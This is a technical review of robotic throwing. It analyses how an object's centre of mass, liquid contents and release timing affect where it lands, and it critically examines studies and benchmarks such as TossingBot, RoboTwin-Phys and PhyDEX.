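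A simple case shows why the position of the mass matters so much here. Suppose the pads have become too weak to resist turning but still carry the object along, like a hinge without friction. The arm then brakes, cutting the speed of the hinge by b. To slow the hinge, the pads give the object a backward impulse J. This slows the centre of mass by J/m and adds a spin of Jd/I, where I is the moment of inertia about the centre of mass. The two effects together have to slow the hinge by b:

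J/m + Jd²/I = b.

Write k² for I/m. The spin that the object gains and the speed that its centre of mass loses are then

Δω = b·d / (k² + d²) and Δv = b·k² / (k² + d²).

For the half-full bottle with frozen contents, k is 3.9 cm. Braking by 0.5 m/s adds 6.3 rad/s of spin to the 4 rad/s it already had from the arm, but slows its centre of mass by only 0.21 m/s. The bottle leaves at 2.97 m/s and travels 0.90 m. The full bottle has d = 0, so it gains no spin, slows by the whole 0.5 m/s and travels 0.64 m. The same movement lands the two bottles 26 cm apart, more than twice the gap with a rigid grip.

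A frictionless hinge is an extreme case, but real objects also gain a lot of spin this way. In the throw that returned to the robot, Liu and colleagues' boomerang left the hand spinning at 51 rad/s, although the hand was turning at no more than 20 rad/s.

### The sliding pivot model

In 2025, Yang Liu and Aude Billard at EPFL published a model of how a thrown object moves between a firm grip and free flight. In their sliding pivot model, the object turns about its contact with the fingers, and that contact can also slide. The inputs are the robot's motion, how the pressing force fades, the properties of the object and the grasp, and the friction and size of the contact. The output is the object's position, velocity and spin when it comes free.

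Liu and colleagues report that the sliding pivot model is nearly as accurate as a more detailed model that computes friction over the whole contact patch, and runs more than 20 times faster. They used this speed to find out which features of a throw control a boomerang's spin. In the simulation, the pressing force fell from 60–90 newtons to 5–15 newtons in 20 to 30 milliseconds, then to zero over another 20 to 35 milliseconds. They sampled 512 combinations of twelve uncertain quantities, including friction, mass and the distance from the fingers to the centre of mass, and varied four settings one at a time for each combination.

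They then tested three of the settings in 16 throws on a real arm, using two boomerangs that weighed 6 and 4 grams.

| Setting and range in simulation | Average change in spin, simulated | Change measured, 6 g | Change measured, 4 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the boomerang in the grip, 0–120° | 15.0 rad/s | 39.1 rad/s | 33.6 rad/s |
| Braking at the elbow, 0–30 rad/s² | 2.4 rad/s | 4.1 rad/s | 3.3 rad/s |
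| Braking at the wrist, 0–60 rad/s² | 1.0 rad/s | 2.4 rad/s | 0.2 rad/s |
| Delay in opening the gripper, 30–80 ms | 0.45 rad/s | not tested | not tested |

The model ranked the three settings correctly for both boomerangs. The simulated and measured changes differ in size, but the simulated figures are averages over a wide range of conditions, and the real arm had only one set. The close match between the highest simulated spin (53.4 rad/s) and the highest measured spin (53.3 rad/s) is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated figure is the maximum over hundreds of conditions that the real throws didn't reproduce.

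The first row nearly isolates the effect of where the mass lies. The fingers held the boomerang well away from its centre of mass, so changing its angle in the grip moved the centre of mass around the fingers while the boomerang's weight, shape and surface stayed the same. Changing the angle alone changed the spin by more than 30 rad/s. The numbers probably won't apply to a bottle that weighs at least 50 times as much, but its spin should still depend on where its centre of mass is relative to the fingers.

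None of this helps a policy that doesn't know where the mass is, because the model requires that information as an input. The model also covers only two fingers gripping an object that moves in a plane. Mahboob and Weng (2026) note this second limitation in *Throwing a Tight Spiral American Football by a Humanoid Robot* and take a different approach for a three-fingered hand. Their robot opens its thumb first, then uses measurements of the ball's motion to keep adjusting its wrist and remaining fingers until the ball has left. The ball tumbled without this control, but with it up to 93.6% of the spin was about the ball's long axis. Because the control is closed-loop during the release, it could in principle react to an unexpected pivot. However, the controller predicts the ball's motion from a model of a football with evenly spread mass, and the experiment used no unbalanced ball.

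### What liquid adds after release

Liquid contents keep moving after the bottle leaves the hand, which changes the bottle's rotation and its position relative to the shared centre of mass. The centre of mass still follows the same path, because the water and the bottle push only on each other, so its range still depends on the velocity at release. In the half-full bottle, the centre of mass starts 4.5 cm from the middle. If the water spreads evenly along the bottle, the centre of mass moves to the middle, and the bottle lands up to 4.5 cm from where it would have landed with frozen contents.

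Nassoy and colleagues used ice to separate the effect of moving water from the effect of its weight. They threw a 28 cm bottle by hand and filmed it at 240 frames per second. The bottle kept turning at about 20 rad/s until it landed when the water was frozen in its base, but with liquid water its rotation slowed quickly and then settled at a lower rate. The slowing was greatest when the bottle was between a quarter and half full, still clear at three-quarters full, and almost absent at a tenth.

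They analysed only throws that landed upright, which could have skewed the results. *Fluid Motion Makes the Bottle-Flip Challenge Mechanically Unintuitive But Viable* covers more than 200 throws, including the failures, which removes most of that worry. The rotation of partly filled bottles slowed in much the same way whether or not they landed upright, while full and empty bottles kept turning at an almost constant rate.

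High-speed film of a thrown bottle one-third full of water shows its rotation slowing in two stages. After release, part of the water runs along the wall toward the cap while the rest stays in the base, and this slows the rotation. About 90 milliseconds after release, the moving water leaves the wall and crosses the bottle as a jet. It hits the opposite wall about 70 milliseconds later, moving against the bottle's rotation, and slows it further. The water then stays mostly at the two ends, and the bottle turns almost like a solid object until it lands.

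Because angular momentum stays constant, we can estimate how much the first stage could slow the spin. The half-full 20 cm bottle has a moment of inertia of roughly 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ kg·m² about its centre of mass when the water is in the base. Spreading the water evenly along the bottle's length raises this to 11.9 × 10⁻⁴ kg·m², which would cut the spin to 42% of its starting value. If half the water went to each end, the spin would fall to 26%.

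Nassoy and colleagues use the position of the centre of mass to explain why a spinning bottle doesn't slow when it is a tenth full. Water in a spinning bottle moves away from the centre of mass, so if that point is above the water's surface, all the water stays in the base. The formula for a partly filled bottle supports this explanation. Given their bottle's length and a shell of 20 to 30 grams, the centre of mass is above the water whenever the bottle is less than about 12 to 15% full. A tenth is below that threshold and a quarter is well above it.

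How much this matters to a robot depends on how fast the bottle spins. In the model that Nassoy and colleagues built, thin slices of water slide along the bottle without affecting one another. Leaving out drag and gravity, each slice accelerates away from the centre of mass at ω² times its distance from it, so a slice that starts at rest moves outward as

x(t) = x₀ cosh(ωt).

At 20 rad/s, a slice of water moves to ten times its starting distance from the centre of mass in 0.15 seconds. At the 4 rad/s of the worked example, it reaches only about three times its starting distance in the whole 0.46-second flight. Bottle-flip measurements are therefore too high an estimate of how much the water moves when the arm swings slowly. They apply better to throws with a quick wrist motion, or to bottles that pivot out of the fingers.

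The slowing isn't always harmful. In the throws described in *Fluid Motion Makes the Bottle-Flip Challenge*, the spin varied widely at release but much less before landing. The water also damped the impact, so the bottle rebounded at less than 40% of its landing speed. The experimenters never got a full or an empty bottle to land upright, despite many attempts. A robot that needs a bottle to land on its base might do better with a partly full one, provided its policy has learned how far such a bottle turns.

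### Motions that tolerate a bad release

A planner can choose a swing in which small release errors have little effect, instead of predicting exactly what the fingers will do. Researchers have worked most on timing errors. Suppose the fingers move at a steady 3 m/s, 45° upward, and let go 10 milliseconds late. The object starts its flight further forward and higher, so it lands about 4 cm too far. If the hand is also still accelerating at 10 m/s², the object leaves 0.1 m/s faster than planned, which adds another 6 cm.

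Slowing the hand at the right rate cancels both errors. In the simplest example, the hand follows the same parabola as the object would in free flight. Wherever the fingers let go, the object continues along that path and lands in the same place.

Liu and Billard (2024), in *Tube Acceleration*, developed a general method for throwing accurately when the exact moment of release is uncertain. Many combinations of position and velocity at release will land an object in a given target. The planner looks for constant joint accelerations that keep the arm within this set of valid states for as long as the release might take. It treats all uncertainty about contact, including friction and soft objects, as uncertainty about the gripper's opening delay. On a seven-joint arm, the method succeeded in 97% of throws in a vertical plane with a variety of complex objects, even though it used only a simple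 ballistic model of the flight.

Another group has since extended the idea from arms on a fixed base to robots that throw with the whole body. According to Plant Services' *AI teaches robot to throw like a pro*, the group combines a version called pullback tube acceleration with a high-frequency residual policy, a learned correction that updates many times a second.

Dawne and Park's FlipItRight first computes the position, velocity and spin an object needs at release to land on a chosen face. It then plans a swing that reaches that velocity early and holds it almost constant for the last 30% of the movement. A timing error of Δt changes the release velocity by about a·Δt, where a is the hand's acceleration, so keeping a small makes the throw less sensitive to early or late release.

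The robot succeeded in 108 of 120 throws with four objects. To measure what the steady phase contributed, Dawne and Park removed it for two of the blocks and threw each one ten times. Success fell from 18 of 20 to 14 of 20, a difference that chance would produce about one time in four. The landing distances are more convincing. Without the steady phase, the average miss grew from 5.2 to 8.2 cm for one block and from 0.2 to 4.1 cm for the other, while throws in each condition varied by only about 1 cm. The planner released objects only 10 to 15 cm before the target, so the flights were short. Velcro on the objects and the table kept the objects from sliding after they landed.

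Neither method corrects for a centre of mass that the planner has in the wrong place. In the worked example, the half-full bottle has an extra 0.18 m/s whether the fingers let go early or late, so a swing that makes the landing point insensitive to timing will still send it about 11 cm too far every time. Tube acceleration can tolerate an offset to the extent that the offset delays the release, or if the target is wide enough that the bottle still lands in it. FlipItRight assumes a known shape and mass, and uses the position of the centre of mass in the hand to convert the required release velocity into a hand velocity. Dawne and Park leave the effect of wrong object properties to future work.

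One of their results suggests that even small errors of this kind matter. An elliptical cylinder had the same mass and central cross-section as one of the blocks, so the planner gave it the same swings. The block landed correctly in all 30 throws and the cylinder in 23, and the cylinder's landing distances varied more. Dawne and Park attribute this to the flat fingertips not holding the curved surface the same way each time, which could leave the cylinder slightly tilted before the swing began. The curved surface may also have affected the release.

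A robot can reduce the effect of an unknown centre of mass by keeping its hand from turning when the fingers open. The offset enters the equation for release velocity only through ω × r, so without rotation every point of the object has the same velocity. If the hand also follows a free-fall parabola, the pads carry no load and nothing makes the object pivot, wherever its centre of mass is. The centre of mass still starts from a different position, which moves the landing point of the 4.5 cm bottle by at most about 6 cm at 45°. The wrist would have to turn against the rest of the arm to keep the hand level, which reduces speed and range, and the robot could no longer use spin to choose how the object lands. Neither tube acceleration nor FlipItRight requires the hand to stop turning.

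## What throwing robots learn from practice

A robot that watches where its throws land can correct a consistent miss, such as one from a misplaced centre of mass, without knowing the cause. This works only if the next throw would otherwise miss in the same way.

### How TossingBot turned an image into a throw

Before 2019, most throwing robots threw balls or darts that a person had placed in the gripper. TossingBot picked up its own objects, so it held them at a different point each time. Zeng and colleagues built the system to work through each pick in five steps:

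1. The camera image becomes a height map of 180 by 140 pixels, each covering a 5 mm square.
2. A projectile formula gives a first estimate of the release speed, v̂, for the target box.
3. A neural network takes the height map and v̂. For every pixel, it outputs a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that a grasp centred there will succeed, and a speed correction δ.
4. Repeating this for all 16 gripper angles makes about 400,000 candidate grasps.
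5. The robot carries out the grasp with the highest score and throws the object at v = v̂ + δ, using the correction for that same grasp.

For a release 45° upward, at a horizontal distance d from the box and a height h above it, the projectile formula is

v̂ = √(g·d² / (d + h)).

The physics calculation treats the object as a point held exactly at its centre of mass and ignores air resistance. The correction δ has to make up for whatever that calculation leaves out.

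The robot could work out the right correction after each throw, even when it missed. Suppose it aims at a box 1 m away, level with the hand, and throws at the formula's speed of 3.13 m/s, but the object lands in a box 1.2 m away. The formula gives 3.43 m/s for that distance, so the right correction for this grasp and the farther box would have been 3.13 − 3.43 = −0.30 m/s. (The network actually corrected the horizontal part of the speed, which at 45° is a fixed fraction of the total.) Because a miss still gave a correct example for the box where the object landed, the system learned from almost every object that left the hand.

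The robot chose half of its grasps and speeds at random at the start of training, and a tenth of them by the end. In a two-hour test, it made 608 grasps an hour. At that pace, the 15,000 training steps would take about 25 hours.

### Judging a grasp by the throw

The grasp scores also needed training examples, and Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of labelling them. In the first, they labelled a grasp successful if the gap between the fingertips showed that the robot was holding something. In the second, they did so only if the object then landed in the right box. In simulation with hammers, the second method made throws much more accurate and grasping slightly better.

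A grip at the end of a hammer's handle can pass the fingertip test every time and still be bad for throwing. If the hammer swings loosely in the fingers, it leaves at a different speed on each throw and mostly misses. Under the second method, those misses lower the grip's score, so the robot stops choosing it. A grip with a large but consistent error can keep a high score because δ cancels the error.

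The robot's preferred grips reflect this. When grasps were labelled by where the hammer landed, the grips clustered on the handle a short distance from the centre of mass. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the opening fingers could hit the rest of the hammer if the robot gripped it closer to the centre of mass, and that throws became less predictable toward the end of the handle. When they removed δ and used only the formula, the grips moved closer to the centre of mass, where the formula's assumption holds.

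All the simulated hammers had the same weight distribution. If some had solid heads and others had hollow ones, the same grip would produce two different release speeds, and training could only teach the robot to favor grips where the difference mattered less.

### Success by type of object

Zeng and colleagues chose the four simulated training objects to be increasingly sensitive to where the robot held them. The rods and hammers were both 16 cm long. If the hammer's head and handle have the same density, its centre of mass is about 4 cm from its midpoint.

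| Simulated object | Position of centre of mass | Formula alone | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Middle | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Cube | Middle | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Rod | Middle, but up to 8 cm from the grip | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| Hammer | Toward the head | 70.4% | 81.2% |

The correction added 1 percentage point for balls, 3 for cubes, 9 for rods and 11 for hammers. The simulation had no air resistance, so these gains came mainly from how objects sat in the grip and left it. Rods balance in the middle but gained almost as much as hammers, which fits the earlier result that the distance from the fingers to the centre of mass is what matters. Hammers still did 5 points worse than rods, which may be due to their uneven balance or their wide head.

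For four simulated objects the network had not trained on, success rose from 50.0% to 66.5%, well below the 88.6% for a mix of the training objects.

On the real arm, the correction made a bigger difference.

| Real objects | Formula alone | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Not seen in training | 58.5% | 82.3% |

These percentages count only objects the robot managed to pick up. It grasped unseen objects in 73.2% of attempts, so about 60% of attempts ended with the object in the right box. Once grasped, unseen objects landed in the right box almost as often as familiar ones, perhaps because the real training set had more than 80 objects and the simulated one only four. Zeng and colleagues attribute the formula's poorer results on the real arm to contact forces and air resistance that it leaves out. They didn't break down the real results by balance,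 so we can't tell how much of the 23-point gain came from off-centre grips.

Fifteen people who threw 80 of the unseen objects from the robot's position averaged 80.1% accuracy. Unlike the robot, they could feel how heavy each object was. Some sorted the objects by weight and changed their grip and throw for each group, but this didn't seem to make them more accurate. The evidence is weak because the participants got tired, and toys and office items rarely weigh much more than they look.

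### What the network recognised

To see what the network had learned, Zeng and colleagues examined the 512 numbers it used to represent each pixel of the height map. When they picked a pixel on a ping-pong ball, the pixels with the most similar numbers were on the other ping-pong balls, not on an orange wooden block of similar colour. A pixel on a pink marker pen matched pixels on the other pens, whatever their colour.

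The paper concludes that the network relied on shape more than on colour or texture. It also considers it plausible that the numbers the network computed reflected physical properties that affect flight. The test can't separate these explanations, because everything in that bin shaped like a ping-pong ball also weighed as much as one. Separating them would require adding a ball that looked the same but was ten times heavier.

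TossingBot could learn how a typical marker pen flies, but not that one particular pen was unusual. Since the network computed δ from the image and the target, a full and an empty carton of the same design would get the same grasp and throwing speed.

The two cartons balance at nearly the same point, so with a firm grip they would leave the hand at the same velocity, but drag would then slow the empty one more. Suppose the carton is 20 cm tall and 7 cm wide, flies broadside and leaves at 3 m/s. With a typical drag coefficient of 1, an empty carton of 30 grams would land about 15 cm short of the formula's 92 cm. A full one, at about 1 kg, would land half a centimetre short.

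In the earlier example, the half-full bottle with frozen contents needs a correction of −0.17 m/s if its base points outward and +0.19 m/s if its base points inward. A full bottle needs no correction. If the network were trained on equal numbers of all three cases, it would learn a correction close to zero, and more practice would not remove the 11 cm misses.

### Throwing a bar whose balance changes

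*Learning to Throw-Flip* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of the centre of mass alone. The arm had to throw a 3D-printed bar so that it landed within 5 cm of a chosen distance and 45° of a chosen angle. Three numbers defined each throw: its upward angle, its speed, and how hard the arm braked while the fingers opened. Braking makes the bar pivot, which adds spin.

The robot started with the results of four different throws and then improved in rounds. In each round, it took the three earlier commands whose results were closest to the target and predicted the results of blending them, assuming that results change in proportion to the blend. It then made three throws with the blend that had the best predicted landing and added their average result to its data.

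The experimenters compared two ways of predicting how the bar would land. One predicted the landing directly from the command. The other predicted the bar's position, velocity and spin at release, then used the projectile equations to calculate its flight.

| Target distance and rotation | Rounds needed, direct prediction | Rounds needed, with flight equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m, 180° | Failed in 5 | 1 |
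| 1.2 m, 360° | Failed in 5 | 5 |
| 1.4 m, 180° | 4 | 4 |
| 1.4 m, 360° | 2 | 1 |

With the flight equations, the robot needed an average of 2.75 rounds, or about eight throws. Direct prediction needed more than 4.5 rounds, which is consistent with the paper's figure of 40% fewer trials. The reduction varied a lot across the four targets. One target showed no reduction, and most of the average reduction comes from the two runs that failed.

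Next, the experimenters moved a 150-gram metal weight from the middle of the bar to the far end. This shifted the centre of mass from 12 cm to 18 cm away from the grip. The bar's total mass, outline and surface stayed the same, but its moment of inertia also changed. The robot now threw the bar too far when given a command that had worked before.

The robot reused its old throws by recalculating each recorded release for the new centre of mass, using the ω × r rule. This assumes that the bar still moves in the fingers as it did before. For a bar spinning at 10 rad/s, a 6 cm shift adds 0.6 m/s to the velocity of the centre of mass.

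With this adjustment, two of three throws were on target after two rounds and all three after the third, so the new bar still took nine throws. When the robot instead started afresh with four new commands and no adjustment, it took five rounds to get two of three throws on target and never got all three in nine rounds. The paper reports an improvement of 70%.

That figure comes from one change to one bar. Three hits in a row are also weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that succeeded only 37% of the time would get them in about one of every 20 sets of three. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the old throws from that of the new centre of mass, because the adjusted method had both. Testing a robot that reused the old throws without adjusting them would have shown how much each contributed.

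The method also needs to be given the new centre of mass. The paper suggests finding it by hanging the object from a string, or by holding the object in several poses and reading a force sensor. Both are practical for a new product that a warehouse will handle thousands of times, but not for every bottle on a conveyor belt.

### Practice on other objects

Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei (2026), in *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments*, trained a policy to throw a simulated milk carton into a basket with up to five obstacles around it. The best version was trained on 250,000 simulated throws. The policy's input included the positions of the object, basket and obstacles and the settings of the throwing motion, but not the object's shape or weight, so it could not throw a banana differently from a carton in the same place.

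| Obstacles | Milk carton (trained) | Banana | Drinks can | Sneaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% | 82% | 87% |

Kasaei and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on new objects to differences in mass distribution and centre of gravity. They never varied either one alone, and the four objects differ in shape and size as well. The training algorithm also made a large difference. With no obstacles, switching from the carton to the banana lowered performance by 3 points under the best algorithm and by 26 under the worst. Some learned throws evidently tolerate more error than others, whatever the object.

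On a real arm with three obstacles, the policy landed a sneaker in the basket in 14 of 20 throws, and in 18 of 20 when the basket was 1.5 times as wide. The arm threw only the sneaker, so these results can't be compared with real throws of the carton.

A robot can learn to throw with much less real practice if it first learns a model of the throw and then practises inside that model, an approach called model-based reinforcement learning. In *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Turcato, Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025) started with ten real throws. From these, their system learned how the object slows in the air and estimated the delay between the command to open the gripper and the object's release. It then adjusted its policy over thousands of simulated throws, with the delay varying from one to the next. In a test, the trained policy landed a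 rubber ball, a tennis ball and a cube in a bin every time, while throws aimed with the projectile formula landed about half the time.

The release depended on the object. For the cube, Turcato and colleagues retrained the flight model on the cube's throws but kept the delay they had estimated for the rubber ball. This was no more accurate than the plain formula, and accuracy improved only when they also estimated the delay for the cube. The two delays, 0.259 and 0.265 seconds, are so close that the hand moves less than 2 cm between them. The estimate probably also reflects other differences in how an object leaves the flexible fingertips.

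The policy trained on the rubber ball also beat the formula when throwing a cylinder and a hammer. But the cameras tracked only each object's geometric centre, not its orientation, so the model couldn't have learned how a hammer's balance affects its throw.

Of these four systems, only one changed the mass distribution while keeping the shape the same.

| Source | Practice | Objects compared | Mass distribution varied alone? |
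|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 15,000 steps on a real arm | Toys, fake fruit, office items | No, it changed with shape |
| *Learning to Throw-Flip* | 9 throws of the altered bar, plus earlier data | One bar with its weight moved | Yes |
| Kasaei and colleagues | 250,000 simulated throws | Carton, banana, can, sneaker | No, it changed with shape |
| Turcato and colleagues | 10 real throws to start | Two balls, cube, cylinder, hammer | No, it changed with shape |

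### When practice can correct a miss

Practice can correct the consistent part of a robot's error, but not the random part. Dawne and Park used no practice throws, and at one target their 100-gram block landed 5.2 cm short on average, with a spread of only 1.2 cm. If the robot had measured one miss and corrected for it, the next throw would typically have been off by about 1.2 × √2 = 1.7 cm. Basing the correction on the average of more throws would bring the typical error closer to 1.2 cm, but not below it.

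Learning from practice works when the hidden property stays fixed, as with a crate of identical full cartons. It can also work when the property changes slowly. Zeng and colleagues mention that repeated throwing reduces the friction of the gripper's fingers, and a system that keeps training can adapt to such a change.

If a hidden property makes landing points vary independently from one object to the next, correcting for the last miss makes throws less accurate. A robot that subtracts the last miss from the next throw adds one object's error to another's, which increases the standard deviation of the landing points from τ to τ√2. In the bottle example, a robot that has just corrected for a half-full bottle held base outward will throw the next one, held base inward, 20 cm short instead of 11 cm. Correcting by the long-run average avoids this increase, but the standard deviation stays at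 τ.

A sorting robot also throws most objects only once, so it rarely gets nine practice throws with the same bottle. Practice with one bottle helps with the next only if the robot can tell that both are filled the same way.

Moving contents cause trouble even when the robot throws the same bottle again. If the robot repeats every movement exactly, the water may move in much the same way, and practice could correct for it. But a correction that changes the swing also changes how the water moves, so what the robot measured on the first throw doesn't quite apply to the second. Zeng and colleagues assumed rigid objects, and the bar in *Learning to Throw-Flip* carried a solid weight, so neither experiment shows how large this effect is.

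A robot that takes measurements during the swing does not need an identical earlier throw. *Learning to Throw-Flip* describes an earlier system, TossNet, which predicts where an object will land from the arm's motion and the forces at its wrist before release. On throws of about 50 cm, its error was about 3 cm, compared with about 15 cm for a physical model that ignored friction. Training TossNet took thousands of throws, but because it measures forces from the object in the hand, its readings can differ between two cartons that look the same.

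## How far success falls when physical properties vary

Two simulated benchmarks from 2026 measure how often learned policies succeed when physical properties change from one attempt to the next. RoboTwin-Phys tests two-armed tasks such as stacking bowls, and PhyDEX tests throwing. Success is low on both, but each benchmark varies several things at once, so its totals don't show how much a moved centre of mass contributes to the failures. Smaller tests that change only one property help isolate its effect.

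### Thirteen changes at once

Zhang and colleagues built RoboTwin-Phys from the 50 tasks of an existing benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, and varied 13 attributes. The table groups these attributes into 11 rows and also shows whether a camera image could reveal each change.

| Attribute | Range | Visible in an image? |
|---|---|---|
| Object's mass | 0.125 to 4 times normal | No |
| Centre of mass | Shifted by up to 1.5 cm along each axis | No |
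| Friction coefficient | 0.01 to 1.25 | No |
| Bounciness | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Damping of an object's joints, such as a door hinge | 0 to 25 | No |
| Damping of the arm and gripper joints | 0.5 to 3 times normal | No |
| Steady push in one direction | Up to a tenth of the object's weight | No |
| Object's size | 0.85 to 1.05 times normal | Yes |
| Table height | Up to 8 cm lower | Yes |
| Table tilt | Up to 2° | Slightly |
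| Camera distance and angle | Up to 10 cm or 10° | Yes |

Nine tasks have narrower ranges because some of the full ranges would make no physical sense. In one task, a 1.5 cm shift could put a slender hammer's centre of mass outside the hammer, so the shift is limited to 2 mm.

Zhang and colleagues also had a planner try the task with the chosen values first, and they left out any attempt it couldn't complete. Some movement therefore works in every remaining attempt, but a policy may not be able to choose it from its observations. This filtering also makes extreme values rarer than one would expect from the ranges. At a friction coefficient of 0.01, fingers pressing with 15 newtons could lift only about 30 grams, so the planner would probably fail at most lifts.

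The group tested five models, with 100 attempts at each task. Fast-WAM, Motus and FACT are world action models, and the other two are vision-language-action models (VLAs).

| Model | No variation | Varied appearance and layout | Physical variation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% |
| FACT | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% |
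| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% |

Adding physical variation lowered Galaxea-VLA's success rate by 55 percentage points and the success rates of the other four models by between 45 and 48. Changes in appearance and layout alone had lowered success rates by at most 6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests of visual variation miss a separate weakness, which all five models share.

### Why the centre of mass can't account for the whole drop

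Several of the added changes don't involve the object's hidden properties. If the table is 8 cm lower, a hand that stops at the height it learned in training will close above the object. Moving the camera shifts everything in the image, and stiffer arm joints change how the robot responds to commands. Any of these changes could make a policy fail even when the object's weight and balance are normal.

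Zhang and colleagues ran only the tests in the last column and took the other figures in the comparison from published results. Differences in model versions or test settings could therefore explain part of the gap, though probably not 45 points of it.

The centre of mass has a fairly narrow range compared with the other hidden properties. For finger pads with a radius of 1 cm, offsetting the centre of mass by 1.5 cm multiplies the grip force an object needs by about 2.5. Quadrupling the mass multiplies that force by 4, and lowering the friction coefficient from 1.25 to 0.01 multiplies it by 125.

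Success on individual tasks also seems to depend little on the object's balance. Ringing a bell involves no lifting, so the bell's balance should hardly matter, yet the five models averaged only 45% on that task. They averaged 73% at shaking a bottle, which puts much more load on the grip. In six other tasks, the benchmark kept the centre of mass within 1 or 2 mm of its normal position, and the models averaged 37%, almost the same as their 38% average across all 50 tasks.

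These comparisons are rough because the paper doesn't report results for individual tasks without physical variation, so the six tasks may have been harder to begin with. But the comparisons still show that success can be low when the centre of mass has barely moved.

Zhang and colleagues could get a better answer from their existing data. Each attempt has a random seed that reproduces all 13 values, so they could sort their 25,000 attempts by the size of the centre-of-mass shift and check whether success falls as the shift grows. The benchmark also allows tests with physical variation alone, but the published results include only tests that combine physical and visual variation.

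### Throwing objects with varied properties

PhyDEX uses three kinds of object. Uniform objects balance in the middle, irregular ones carry more weight toward one end, and dynamic ones change their mass and centre of mass during the attempt. The robot throws each kind at one fixed target, several fixed targets or a moving target, which makes nine tasks.

Vo and colleagues tested three models. GR00T N1.7 is a general-purpose VLA, DynamicVLA is a smaller one designed to react quickly, and ForceVLA also receives readings from a force sensor at the wrist. They trained a separate copy of each model for each task and gave each copy 50 attempts.

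Only 16 of the 1,350 attempts succeeded: 4 by GR00T (an average success rate of 0.9%), 1 by DynamicVLA (0.2%) and 11 by ForceVLA (2.4%). Fourteen of the successes were with uniform objects, and none was with a moving target.

Success may be higher for uniform objects partly because they are balanced, but the three kinds of object also differ in shape. The benchmark has 46 uniform objects, 37 irregular ones and only 4 dynamic ones. Success is also so close to zero that it is hard to measure how much imbalance lowers it.

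Most attempts ended before the throw.

| How the attempt failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The arm made no real progress toward the object | 28.8% |
| The hand arrived in a pose that allowed no grasp | 22.0% |
| The fingers failed to secure the object, or dropped it before release | 38.5% |
| The robot released the object but missed | 10.6% |

About 89% of failures fall in the first three rows. Of these rows, only the third could involve hidden properties, because it includes objects that slipped out during the lift or swing. The robot gripped the object in about 21% of attempts but released it in only about 12%, counting both misses and successes. If both figures cover the same attempts, the robot gripped and then lost the object in roughly one attempt in ten. Hidden properties could therefore have contributed to these drops and to the misses, which together make up about a fifth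 of all attempts.

The misses may have other causes too. Vo and colleagues recorded the training throws at 10 steps a second, and a hand moving at 3 m/s travels 30 cm between steps. At that speed, releasing an object half a step late would send it about 20 cm too far. A policy could learn to open the fingers between recorded steps, but the data contains little information about the timing.

The planner that produced those training throws sometimes missed even when given the object's properties, because its calculation assumed a rigid grip and ignored air resistance. When a throw missed in simulation, the planner shifted its aim by half the predicted miss and tried again. The training data contains only the throws that eventually succeeded.

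### Results with less variation

Vo and colleagues tested how much the variety of conditions mattered by using a diversity score that scales every random range by the same proportion. At full diversity, the object can lie up to 10 cm from its usual position and point in any direction. The cameras move by up to 5 cm and 5°, the lighting changes, and mass, balance and friction vary. At zero diversity, none of these conditions change. The table gives success rates for throws at a single fixed target.

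| Model and object | Full diversity | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T, uniform | 6% | 6% | 18% |
| GR00T, irregular | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| GR00T, dynamic | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| ForceVLA, uniform | 10% | 16% | 44% |
| ForceVLA, irregular | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| ForceVLA, dynamic | 0% | 8% | 22% |

DynamicVLA's success rate never exceeded 6%. ForceVLA's average rose from 3.3% to 35.3% with all variation removed, but this gain doesn't measure how much hidden properties reduce success. When the object always starts in the same place under the same lighting, a policy can succeed by repeating one movement. Since most failures at full diversity came before the robot had a secure grip, the fixed positions and cameras probably account for more of the gain than the fixed object weights.

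The last column shows results without variation, where every copy of an object has the same weight and balance, so a policy can infer both from the object's appearance. ForceVLA landed 22 of 50 uniform objects and 20 of 50 irregular ones. Although the two groups also differ in shape, this suggests that objects with off-centre weight are not especially hard to throw when a policy can learn where the weight lies. Dynamic objects were much harder, and ForceVLA landed 11 of 50.

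### Giving the models the true properties

In another test, the models received each object's true mass, centre of mass and friction along with the robot's joint positions. With uniform objects and a single fixed target, success rose by 12.5% for GR00T and 24% for ForceVLA but did not change for DynamicVLA. These figures are probably percentage points, since Vo and colleagues also say success roughly doubled.

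This is the paper's most direct evidence that missing information limits the models' performance. It doesn't isolate the effect of the centre of mass, because the models received all three properties together. The test also left out irregular objects, for which the centre of mass should matter most. With uniform objects, the only offset was the random shift of up to 15 mm. By the earlier formula for a rigid grip, a 15 mm shift changes the range of a throw by about 4% if the hand turns at 4 rad/s, or 14% at 14 rad/s.

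A useful control would be to give the models the properties of a different object. If success still rose, the improvement would come from the extra training or extra inputs rather than from knowing the object's actual properties.

ForceVLA's larger gain than GR00T's is also surprising, because its wrist sensor already measures the load, so the true values should have been partly redundant. They may have helped because the model had them before the robot touched the object, when the sensor could not yet measure its weight. ForceVLA also reached the throwing stage more often than DynamicVLA, and if it did so more often than GR00T too, there were more throws that the true values could improve.

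### Three cubes that look the same

The test on a real arm used the three 3D-printed cubes described earlier. Vo and colleagues collected 300 demonstrations with each cube, trained the models on them, and had each model throw each cube 50 times at a basket beyond the arm's reach.

| Cube | GR00T N1.7 | DynamicVLA | ForceVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 0% | 58% |
| Metal insert near one corner | 12% | 0% | 56% |
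| Hollow, with low-friction tape on the fingers | 4% | 0% | 40% |

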